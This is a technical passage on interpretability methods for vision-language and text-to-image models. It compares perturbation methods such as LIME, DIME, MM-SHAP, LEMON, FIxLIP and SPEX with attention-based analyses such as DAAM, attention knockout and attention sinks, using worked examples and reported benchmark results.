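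Cohen and colleagues wanted a more reliable way to test heatmaps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Their test uses the generative model Stable Diffusion to inpaint, or repaint, the highest-ranked regions of a picture so that they show the classifier's second choice of class. The heatmap passes if the classifier switches to that class. The table shows how far the average heatmap's score was from that of a random ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger distance means the test separates real heatmaps from random ones more clearly.

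| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On ViT, a transformer network of the kind many vision-language models use, blurring and filling with the average colour did about as well as inpainting, while deletion did much worse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fill, because the inpainting test also has a stricter criterion for success, whereas the other tests count a switch to any class.

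Inpainting has the same drawback as replacing words with fluent substitutes, because the new content has its own meaning. The explanation also depends on what the generator can produce. For two of the classifiers, Stable Diffusion could reliably generate only 661 of the ImageNet classes. Inpainting is slow, too. This matters more for LIME, which uses hundreds of perturbations, than for a test that inpaints each picture a few times.

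### One image region and one word

Even a perfect fill would leave the problem of combined effects. Take a photograph of a dog on a beach, and let the two units be the region that shows the dog and the word "dog" in the text. Consider three models:

- One answers the question "What colour is the dog?" and gives the right answer only if it has both the region and the word.
- Another judges whether the caption "a dog on a beach" matches the picture. If the program paints sand over the dog and also deletes the word, the remaining caption matches the empty beach.
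- The last sorts posts by topic, and either the region or the word is enough for it to choose "pets".

The target is 1 if the model gives the right answer, finds a match or chooses "pets", and 0 otherwise.

| Region | Word | Both needed | Must match | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| kept | removed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| removed | kept | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

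With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is again the average target when the unit is present minus the average when it is absent. When both units are needed, this is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. When they must match, it is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0. When either suffices, it is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

| | Both needed | Must match | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each unit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
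| Intercept | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| R squared | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Fall in target when one unit is removed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both units are needed, the surrogate predicts 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 for the four masks. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors sum to 0.25. The squared deviations of the target from its mean sum to 0.75, so R squared is 1 − 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.67.

All three regressions have a unique solution, so they are well-posed in Hadamard's sense. However, the model that needs both units and the model that needs only one of the two, no matter which, get the same coefficients and differ only in the intercept. For the matching model, both coefficients are zero, although removing either unit reverses the verdict. Removing one unit at a time cannot distinguish "both needed" from "must match", and it makes both units appear irrelevant when either one suffices.

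The fill also affects the coefficients here. If the program covers the dog with a grey patch instead of sand, the shortened caption may no longer match the picture when both units are missing. The matching model's target for that case would then be 0, and both coefficients would rise from 0 to 0.5.

### How the choice of masks changes the coefficients

So far all four masks have counted equally. Suppose instead that the program keeps each unit independently with probability p. The coefficient of each unit is then p when both are needed, 2p − 1 when both must be kept or both removed, and 1 − p when either is enough.

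| Probability of keeping a unit | Both needed | Must match | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

As p approaches 1, the coefficients approach the effects of removing one unit at a time. For the matching model, even their sign depends on p. Changing p changes what the coefficients measure, much as changing LIME's kernel width does, so an explanation needs to include the value of p.

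A good fit doesn't rule out an interaction. At p = 0.9, the surrogate for the matching model has an R squared of 0.78 because only 1% of the masks remove both units, which is the combination that would reveal the surrogate's error.

### How much accuracy an additive model keeps

Whether such interactions matter in practice depends on the task. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that are a sum of one part for the text and another for the image:

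f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − (1/N²) Σⱼ Σₖ f(tⱼ, vₖ)

Here f is the model's score, tᵢ and vᵢ are the text and image of example i, and N is the number of examples. The first term averages over all images for the given text, the second averages over all texts for the given image, and the third is the overall average. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive scores have a smaller squared error over all N² pairings. If each of two captions matches only its own picture, and f is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the additive score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for all four pairings, so it does not distinguish matches from mismatches.

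They applied the test to LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about pictures by choosing from a list of answers. VQA 2.0 and GQA are question sets whose designers tried to make both the question and the picture necessary. The Twitter task is to classify the sentiment of posts with pictures, and the best model for it was a support vector machine that can multiply image and text features.

| Task | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of its additive version | Always giving the commonest answer |
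|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| Twitter sentiment | 80.9% | 80.7% | 66.2% |

LXMERT depends heavily on interactions between question and picture. On Twitter sentiment, a simple linear model reached only 76.1%, and the better model kept almost all of its gain over that score in its additive version, which removes interactions between image and text. Hessel and Lee found the same on six of seven tasks that nobody had balanced to require both inputs. On the seventh, judging how the text and picture of a tweet relate, the additive version lost 2.4 points on a 100-point scale.

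Accuracy is a lenient test for an additive model, because a classifier only has to put each prediction on the correct side of a threshold. In the example where both units are needed, the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the full input and at most 0.25 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every mask correctly even though R squared is 0.67. Hessel and Lee point out that with one yes-or-no feature per modality, an additive classifier can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except the rule that the two features must match and the rule that they must differ. They also sampled more than five million random logical rules with three features per modality, and an additive classifier could reproduce none of them perfectly.

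EMAP tests a model on a whole dataset by swapping entire pictures and texts. Its results can show a LIME user that additive explanations are likely to mislead on a task, but not which words and regions are involved. The additive part may also contain interactions between words, or between regions, that LIME would miss.

### DIME: separating the two parts

*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same decomposition to explain a single prediction. It calculates the additive part of the model's score for the chosen answer and subtracts it from the full score, which leaves the interaction between picture and text. It then runs LIME twice on each part, once perturbing only the picture and once only the text, which gives four explanations.

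In the dog example, suppose the reference data contain pictures with and without a dog and texts with and without the word, in all four combinations equally often. DIME then distinguishes the three models:

| Coefficient of each unit | Both needed | Must match | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the additive part | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| In the interaction part | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

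The negative interaction in the last column means that the two units duplicate each other, so having both adds less than the sum of their separate contributions.

Lyu and colleagues tested DIME on artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. Each example had two lists of ten random numbers, d₁ and d₂, and a network learned to predict whether the sum of all 20 numbers plus the inner product of the lists was positive. The additive contribution of each number in d₁ is its own value, and its interaction is its product with the matching number in d₂. Over 1,000 examples, DIME's two explanations for d₁ had average correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with these true values, compared with 0.70 and 0.63 for LIME's single explanation.

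Despite those lower figures, LIME measured the total effect of a number in d₁ fairly well. With d₂ fixed, that effect is the sum of the number's additive contribution and its interaction. The two are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so even a perfect measurement of their sum would have a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each. DIME adds a way to separate the two.

For real models, Lyu and colleagues changed the question about an image and compared the image explanations before and after. With LXMERT on VQA 2.0, the additive explanation changed by a cosine distance of 0.001 and the interaction explanation by 0.808. The 0.001 figure is weak evidence because the additive image part is by definition an average over many questions, so it would stay nearly constant even if the averages had no useful meaning.

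In one example from the DIME paper, LXMERT correctly answers "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?" Plain LIME highlights both the table and a glass bottle. DIME's additive explanation highlights several glass objects, while its interaction explanation highlights only the table. Five annotators judged whether each of 52 predictions rested on the text, the image, their interaction or a mixture. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 out of 5 with LIME to 3.77 with DIME, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators always saw LIME's explanations first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same prediction a second time.

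DIME separates additive effects from interactions, but its results depend on the reference examples used to compute the averages. It also requires many model runs, about S × N² for N reference examples and S perturbations if done directly. Lyu and colleagues reduce this to about S × N runs per explanation, after an initial N², by storing the scores of all pairings. With 100 references and 800 perturbations, each explanation then takes 80,000 runs instead of eight million. A third modality would raise the number of initial runs to N³. Because DIME perturbs one modality at a time, its explanation can show that an image region and a word both take part in interactions, but not whether they interact with each other.

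### MM-SHAP: one share per modality

Some users want to know only how much a model relies on pictures and how much on text. Parcalabescu and Frank show that deleting the whole picture and measuring the loss of accuracy is not a reliable test of this for matching tasks. A model that correctly rejects a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat will probably also reject the caption when the picture is missing. Its accuracy then does not change, so the picture appears irrelevant even if the model used it.

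Their alternative, MM-SHAP, estimates a Shapley value φⱼ for every word and image patch and adds up the absolute values within each modality:

text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models detect small errors in captions, the average text share for correct captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT, and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether such models rely more on images or on text, and these results suggest that the answer depends on the model. The text share also varies with the input. For LXMERT on ordinary photographs, it was 35.5% with the right caption and 62.8% with a random one.

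A model's text share, unlike its accuracy, does not depend on whether its answers are right. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% on a counting test with small numbers to 42.6% on one designed to catch models that favour small numbers, but its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%.

A balanced share does not mean that a model combines its inputs. In the dog example, each unit has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the model needs both units or either one suffices, so the text share is 50% in both cases. For the matching model, both values are 0, so the share is undefined.

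Sampling error can also push the share towards 50%. MM-SHAP uses 2p + 1 masks for p units, or 81 masks for 40 units. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the resulting errors average out over a dataset. This holds for signed values but not for absolute ones. If a unit's true value is 0 and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05, its average absolute value is about 0.04, so 20 such units add 0.8 to their modality's total. With equal numbers of words and patches, the error would add similar amounts to both totals. Rerunning the procedure with ten times as many masks would show how much of the balance comes from noise.

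### LEMON: one regression with grouped units

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, reduce the cost by fitting a single regression to masks that cover all modalities at once. LEMON chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/2N) Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σₘ τₘ √(Σ_{j in m} βⱼ²) + λρ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

N is the number of perturbations. The first term is LIME's weighted squared error. The second term penalises each modality m as a group and can set all its coefficients to zero together, with τₘ correcting for the size of the group. The third term is the Lasso penalty on individual units. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and ρ divides it between them. In the question-answering tests, ρ was 0.9, so the Lasso penalty had most of the weight.

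The table compares LEMON with the other two methods on VQA 2.0. A higher deletion score is better, and stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Model and method | Deletion score | Stability | Queries (thousands) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DIME | 1.279 | 0.920 | 180.9 | 61.3 |
| CLIP, MM-SHAP | 0.757 | 0.716 | 96.0 | 9.8 |
| CLIP, LEMON | 1.099 | 0.679 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
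| LXMERT, DIME | 1.412 | 0.554 | 263.6 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT, MM-SHAP | 0.991 | 0.688 | 103.6 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT, LEMON | 1.373 | 0.602 | 5.1 | 20.6 |

Qin and colleagues report that LEMON needs 35 to 67 times fewer queries than these methods on CLIP; for LXMERT, the table gives 20 to 51 times. The query counts may be wrong, because in all six rows the standard deviation is about 57% of the mean, which is what a running total over successive examples would produce. The ratios would still be correct if every method counted queries in the same way. The savings in time are smaller. LEMON was about eight times as fast as DIME on CLIP and twice as fast on LXMERT, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as MM-SHAP.

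LEMON's deletion scores are close to DIME's, although deletion tests partly repeat the procedure that produced the explanation. On CLIP, LEMON's explanations were the least stable of the three. Qin and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to random perturbations and to how sparse regression chooses between correlated units, and they suggest combining several runs.

LEMON has also been applied to a medical model that combines a chest X-ray, clinical notes and vital signs. On average across 24 findings, the X-ray received 68% of the total coefficient weight, the notes 26% and the vital signs 6%. In 95.8% of cases, at least one of the eight highest-ranked image regions had at least a tenth of its area inside the area marked by radiologists. This is a lenient criterion, and agreement with radiologists measures only how plausible an explanation is. In one case of suspected edema, nearly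 all of the weight went to the word "edema" in the notes, a useful warning that the model may be repeating a suspicion instead of reading the X-ray.

LEMON reduces the computation needed for a joint explanation and groups the units by modality, but its surrogate has no interaction terms, so it doesn't represent how the separate effects combine. In the dog example, with equal weights and a negligible penalty, it would give the same coefficients as the ordinary regression, including zeros for the matching model.

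### Adding interaction terms

A surrogate can represent a combined effect if it has a coefficient for every pair of units:

ŷ(z) = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢ zᵢ + Σ_{i<j} βᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ

The product zᵢzⱼ is 1 only when the mask keeps both units. In the dog example, this surrogate fits all three models exactly, with pair coefficients of 1 when both units are needed, 2 when they must match and −1 when either suffices. A user who suspects one particular pair can skip the regression and calculate the interaction from four queries that keep all other units in place. The interaction is the target with both units, minus the two targets with only one of them, plus the target with neither.

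Searching for unknown pairs costs far more, because their number grows with the square of the number of units.

| Units | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 226 | 25,425 | 1,898,400 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

The row with 226 units describes a version of CLIP with 196 image patches and a 30-token text. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) fit such a surrogate to CLIP's matching score with a method called FIxLIP. To keep the regression manageable, they can restrict it to the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one token, or to the 2,556 pairs among the 72 units with the largest separate effects. The second restriction could miss the interaction in the dog example's matching model, where the separate effects are zero at p = 0.5.

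FIxLIP needs fewer model runs because CLIP encodes images and texts separately and compares them only at the end. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts takes 2,000 runs but gives a million scores, one for each pairing. These scores are not independent, so they contain less information than scores from a million separate masks would. In the experiments, reusing the encodings this way made querying the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. This shortcut does not work for models such as LXMERT, which combine image and text while processing them.

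Baniecki and colleagues tested the interactions with pictures made of four smaller images, each picture paired with a text naming the objects. A correct explanation has positive interactions between each word and the image of its object, and negative ones between the word and the other images. The score is the share of the total interaction weight that has the correct sign, and a random explanation scores 0.25.

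| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Shapley values cannot do well with four objects because they give each patch a single score rather than one for each word. Baniecki and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, and it confirms that this format loses information. XCLIP scores highest on this test because it estimates only interactions between patches and tokens. It does poorly on a deletion test, probably because it leaves out the individual effects of patches and tokens and the interactions within each modality.

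Faithfulness again depended on the probability p of keeping a unit. FIxLIP did better with p = 0.7 when the test removed up to half of the input, and with p = 0.3 when it removed more. Baniecki and colleagues prefer larger values of p when the aim is to keep images recognisable and captions unambiguous. In one of their examples, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch showing the word "dollar", so CLIP had matched the image and text for the wrong reason. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same pairwise surrogate to a biomedical model.

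### Searching for a few large interactions

FIxLIP stops at pairs, and the number of larger combinations soon makes a complete regression impossible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing all the combinations by assuming that only a few matter. They write the target as a sum of parity terms:

f(m) = Σₖ F(k) · (−1)^⟨m, k⟩

Here m is the mask, k marks a set of units, and ⟨m, k⟩ is the number of units in the set that the mask keeps. Each term is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. The matching model needs only two terms:

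f = 1/2 + 1/2 · (−1)^(m₁ + m₂)

The model that needs both units takes four terms. A rule that defeats a linear surrogate can therefore be simple in this form.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients F(k) add up in groups. If a group contains only one large coefficient, changing the masks in a planned way flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the units involved. The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. For n units, s important terms and combinations of up to d units, computation grows roughly with s·d·n, compared with nᵈ for listing all combinations. With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs about 3,840 × log₂ n queries, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 units.

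SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with R squared measured on 10,000 random masks per example. For long inputs, its surrogate was up to 20% better than methods that score units separately. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified the joint effect of "never" and "fails", while scoring the words separately gave both a positive sentiment. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor designed to need fewer queries, describes SPEX as the first robust interaction method to reach about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for an earlier general framework.

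The main tests of SPEX used text, and the evidence for vision-language models is a case study of image patches. Like ContextCite, SPEX removes half of the units on average, so the interactions it finds and its R squared describe how the model behaves on heavily damaged inputs. SPEX also has trouble when the model's output depends slightly on each of hundreds of combinations of units, because many of those combinations fall into the same groups.

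## Cross-attention: what masking inputs can and cannot show about it

Masking inputs can show that a word and an image region interact, but not where the model combines them. CLIP's matching score contains many such interactions, even though CLIP combines the image and text only at the end. Other models combine them inside the network, through attention. Masking measures how the output changes when a word or region is missing, but it reveals much less about how information passes between the text and the image.

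### One attention head

In cross-attention, each position in the receiving stream has a query vector q, and each token in the other stream has a key vector k and a value vector v. An attention head combines them as follows:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

In an image generator, i is an image position, j is a word of the prompt, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the weight given to word j at position i, and the weights at each position add up to 1. The head's output oᵢ is the average of the words' value vectors, weighted by aᵢⱼ.

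Suppose the prompt is "snow fox", the picture has only two positions, the centre and the ground, and every query, key and value is a single number. The queries are 1.1 at the centre and −1.1 on the ground, the keys are 0 for "snow" and 1 for "fox", and the values are 9 for "snow" and 1 for "fox". At the centre, the scores are 0 for "snow" and 1.1 for "fox". Their exponentials are 1 and about 3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. On the ground, the weights are reversed, and the output is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.

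At the centre, "fox" has three quarters of the attention weight but contributes only a quarter of the output, because its value is small. The attention weight also differs from the effect of blocking the path from "snow" to the centre. Blocking sets that path's attention score to minus infinity, so the weight of "snow" becomes 0 and the weight of "fox" rises to 1. The output at the centre falls from 3 to 1, and the output at the ground does not change.

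Removing "snow" from the prompt is a different intervention. Neither position can attend to the word, and the vector for "fox" also changes because the text encoder computes each word's vector in context. Suppose the value of "fox" is 2 on its own.

| | Centre | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight of "snow" | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Normal output | 3 | 7 |
| Output with the path from "snow" to the centre blocked | 1 | 7 |
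| Output with "snow" removed from the prompt | 2 | 2 |

At the centre, the path effect is −2 and the removal effect is −1. LIME measures only the removal effect, after it has passed through the rest of the network. Stable Diffusion repeats this calculation in several heads and many layers at every denoising step.

### Separate layers or one sequence

Stable Diffusion has separate cross-attention layers, as do some vision-language models, including LXMERT, Google DeepMind's Flamingo and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Many other vision-language models place image and text tokens in one sequence and process them together with self-attention. *From Vision to Language* (2026) describes this design in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

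Self-attention uses the same formula but takes all queries, keys and values from one sequence. When that sequence holds both image and text, the image tokens share a fixed total of attention weight with the words of the question and the answer written so far. Such a model has no separate cross-attention layer, so the part to explain is the self-attention that carries information from image tokens to text tokens.

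### Why masks do not determine the routing

Different attention weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the text encoder has mixed the two words of "snow fox" so that both have a value of 5. The weights add up to 1, so the output is 5 at every position, whether the head's weights are 0.25 and 0.75 or 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting a word does not distinguish these cases, because the remaining word always gets a weight of 1. Inputs and outputs therefore do not uniquely determine the weights, however many perturbations are used.

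Text encoders move information between tokens. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded whole prompts, replaced the vectors of selected tokens with those of blank padding tokens, and generated pictures from the result. They studied four image generators and report mainly on FLUX-schnell, using 1,053 prompts. They used a vision-language model to judge what the pictures showed.

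The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an". The vector for "lic" alone produced a pelican, and the vectors for "pe" and "an" did not. Across the words and phrases tested, at least one token was enough by itself in 89% of cases. Blanking out the insufficient tokens rarely did harm. Over 339 prompts, it lowered the share of pictures that failed to match the prompt from 16.5% to 13%, a net improvement of 12 prompts.

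Masking tokens before encoding would give a different result. Deleting "pe" and "an" from "pelican" leaves "lic", which is unlikely to produce an image of a pelican, so all three tokens would probably look necessary. They are necessary in the input, but the encoder gathers their meaning into one token before the image generator receives it.

Information also moves between words. The vector for "pool" alone produced a billiard table when the prompt was "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool when it was "a pool by a chair". LIME could show that removing "table" brings back the swimming pool, but not whether the image positions had received the information about billiards from the vector for "table" or the vector for "pool".

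Kaplan and colleagues found such transfers in 11% of 15,950 pairs of words or phrases. The figure is rough because the judging model agreed with people on only 81% of the cases they checked for this test. Transfers depend on the encoder. T5, the main text encoder in FLUX, passes information in both directions along the prompt, while CLIP's encoder passes it only from earlier tokens to later ones.

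### DAAM's heat maps

Researchers with access to a model can look at its attention weights directly, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *What the DAAM*. They had considered perturbing the prompt, but in pilot experiments even minor changes produced very different pictures. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), needs only one run. It makes a heat map for a word by enlarging each layer's attention weights for that word to the size of the picture and adding them up over all heads, layers and denoising steps.

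To test the maps, the researchers generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and outlined by hand the object that each noun named. They turned each heat map into a region by keeping the pixels above 40% of its maximum. The score was the overlap between this region and the hand-drawn one divided by their combined area, averaged and expressed as a percentage. DAAM scored 60.7, compared with 21.1 for marking the whole picture and 53.6 for STEGO, a segmentation program trained without labels. CLIPSeg, which was trained on labelled outlines, scored 71.6. DAAM had an advantage over STEGO because it had access to the prompt. DAAM still scored 58.3 on prompts with randomly swapped nouns.

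People also rated maps for words of every kind, scoring those for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

These results show that the weights for "monkey" are high where the monkey is, but not that blocking those weights would remove it. The human ratings measure plausibility. One observation does connect a map with an effect. The maps for descriptive adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they modify, and when the researchers held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed.

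Kaplan and colleagues' findings limit what such a map can show. The map for "pool" shows where the model uses the vector for "pool", and that vector may stand for a billiard table. Later researchers have also altered selected cross-attention heads or layers to see whether an object or a style disappears from the picture, as Prakash and colleagues describe.

### Do attention weights explain outputs?

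The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to combine the words.

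Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of attention averaged 0.37 with a gradient-based measure and about 0.30 with the effect of leaving out each word. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were below 0.15. In one negative review, the network put most of its attention on "waste". The researchers found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

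Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that the network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so inserting different weights by hand creates a combination that training never produced. Alternatives are also easy to find when a typical review has 179 weights and the output is one number, and finding another possible explanation does not make the first one wrong.

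They then trained whole networks to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the weights were arbitrary, they used them in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

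| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| From the ordinary network | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Ordinary attention weights evidently contain information about which words matter. On two of these tasks the alternative weights were much less useful, but for anaemia they were just as good, so Jain and Wallace's objection still holds for that task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks barely need attention, and they set those aside as poor tests. On one set of news articles, using equal weights lowered the original network's F1 by only 0.004.

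The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation has to do. In the "snow fox" example, the weight of 0.75 for "fox" correctly describes how the head averages its inputs, but it poorly predicts what would happen without the word. This mismatch grows when the network mixes information between words before the attention layer. When Jain and Wallace used a network without this mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

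Later papers have not settled the matter. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites the view that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) relays a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who ask why it matters whether attention is faithful when methods built to measure importance already exist. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) bases its conclusion on a study of how well explanations help people understand a model, which is a different standard from faithfulness.

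### Blocking paths in vision-language models

Attention knockout directly measures the effects of attention paths. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) adds minus infinity to the chosen attention scores in every head, and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The image tokens stay in the sequence, and all other paths remain open. *From Vision to Language* uses the technique to stop chosen parts of a question from taking in information from the image.

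*Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) contrasts knockout with deleting image tokens. After a knockout, the other image tokens can still receive information from the blocked ones and may pass it on. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the tokens that received little attention from the text had little effect, even when they made up 90% of the image. Blocking the 10% that received the most attention more than halved performance on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures.

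Attention helps locate the important part of an image, but only roughly. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) systematically removed image tokens and scored each one's contribution. Many of the tokens that contributed had high attention weights, but so did many that contributed nothing important. Even within the main object, only a few tokens mattered.

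*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that knockout measures how much cutting a path hurts a model's performance, not whether the model normally uses that path. Rescaling the remaining weights can also distort the result. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5. The output is 1, and all of it comes from the second token. Blocking the first token raises the second's weight to 1 and the output to 5, so a token that sends no information has a large path effect.

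### Image tokens that attract attention for no visible reason

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes image tokens that get high attention whatever word the model is processing. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same patches stood out for "knife" and for "cup". Their internal vectors had extreme values in the same few coordinates as the start-of-text token, which is known to absorb attention in language models. Masking these tokens, which the paper calls visual attention sinks, had no significant effect on performance.

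In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for sinks in ten vision-language models. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the image's attention and lay outside the object the question was about. The key vectors of these tokens pointed in the same direction as the key of the token that absorbs most attention in the text. Giving that key to eight random image tokens in each picture drew 91% to 97% of the image's attention to them, while a random key of the same length drew at most 9%.

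The researchers then edited the sinks' keys to remove this attraction, but left their values unchanged. The table shows how much of the image's attention the sinks held before the edit, in the layer where they were strongest, and how many answers stayed the same afterward.

| Model | Attention held by sinks | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 99% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 97% |
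| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81% | 78% |

In the first three models, the freed attention went back to the text token instead of spreading over the image. The sinks had held much of the attention on the image while passing on almost nothing. In most of Gemma-4's layers, however, a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the sequence, so the question cannot reach the usual text token, and image tokens take its place. These have values of ordinary size, so they affect the output. The edit also barely reduced the attention they received, so the changed answers do not measure the effect of removing them. Qwen3-VL-2B fits the general conclusion less well, since its sinks were weak but a fifth of its answers changed.

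Kang and colleagues report better performance on a range of tasks after redirecting the attention that sinks absorb to the rest of the image in selected heads. However, when Zhang and colleagues forced this attention onto the image, attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. Zhang's group used newer models and a different procedure, so both results may be right.

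A LIME-style explanation has an advantage over an attention map. If greying out a patch does not change the answer, the patch gets a coefficient near zero, even if it is bright on the map.

### Methods that combine attention with other signals

*AtMan* (2023) perturbs the attention matrices instead of the input. It weakens the attention paid to one token at a time and builds a relevance map from the changes in the output. It therefore measures path effects, but only the combined effect of all the paths out of a token.

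*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) uses gradients instead. For each token of the answer, it multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect the token, and keeps the positive products. It passes these through the layers, giving later layers more influence, then averages the resulting maps over the whole answer, giving more weight to tokens the model was confident about and to tokens closely related to the prompt.

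Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.250 with maps of where people looked for the answer, compared with 0.015 for raw attention. In a deletion test that removed the top 30% of image patches, where lower scores are better, GLIMPSE scored 0.617, raw attention 0.723 and the human maps 0.589. The human maps also scored better than GLIMPSE at all other levels of deletion and insertion, although their makers knew nothing about the model's workings.

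The comparison included no method that masks inputs, so it does not show that GLIMPSE improves on LIME. The result also depends on giving later layers extra influence, since agreement with people turned negative without it. Shen reports the settings that performed best.

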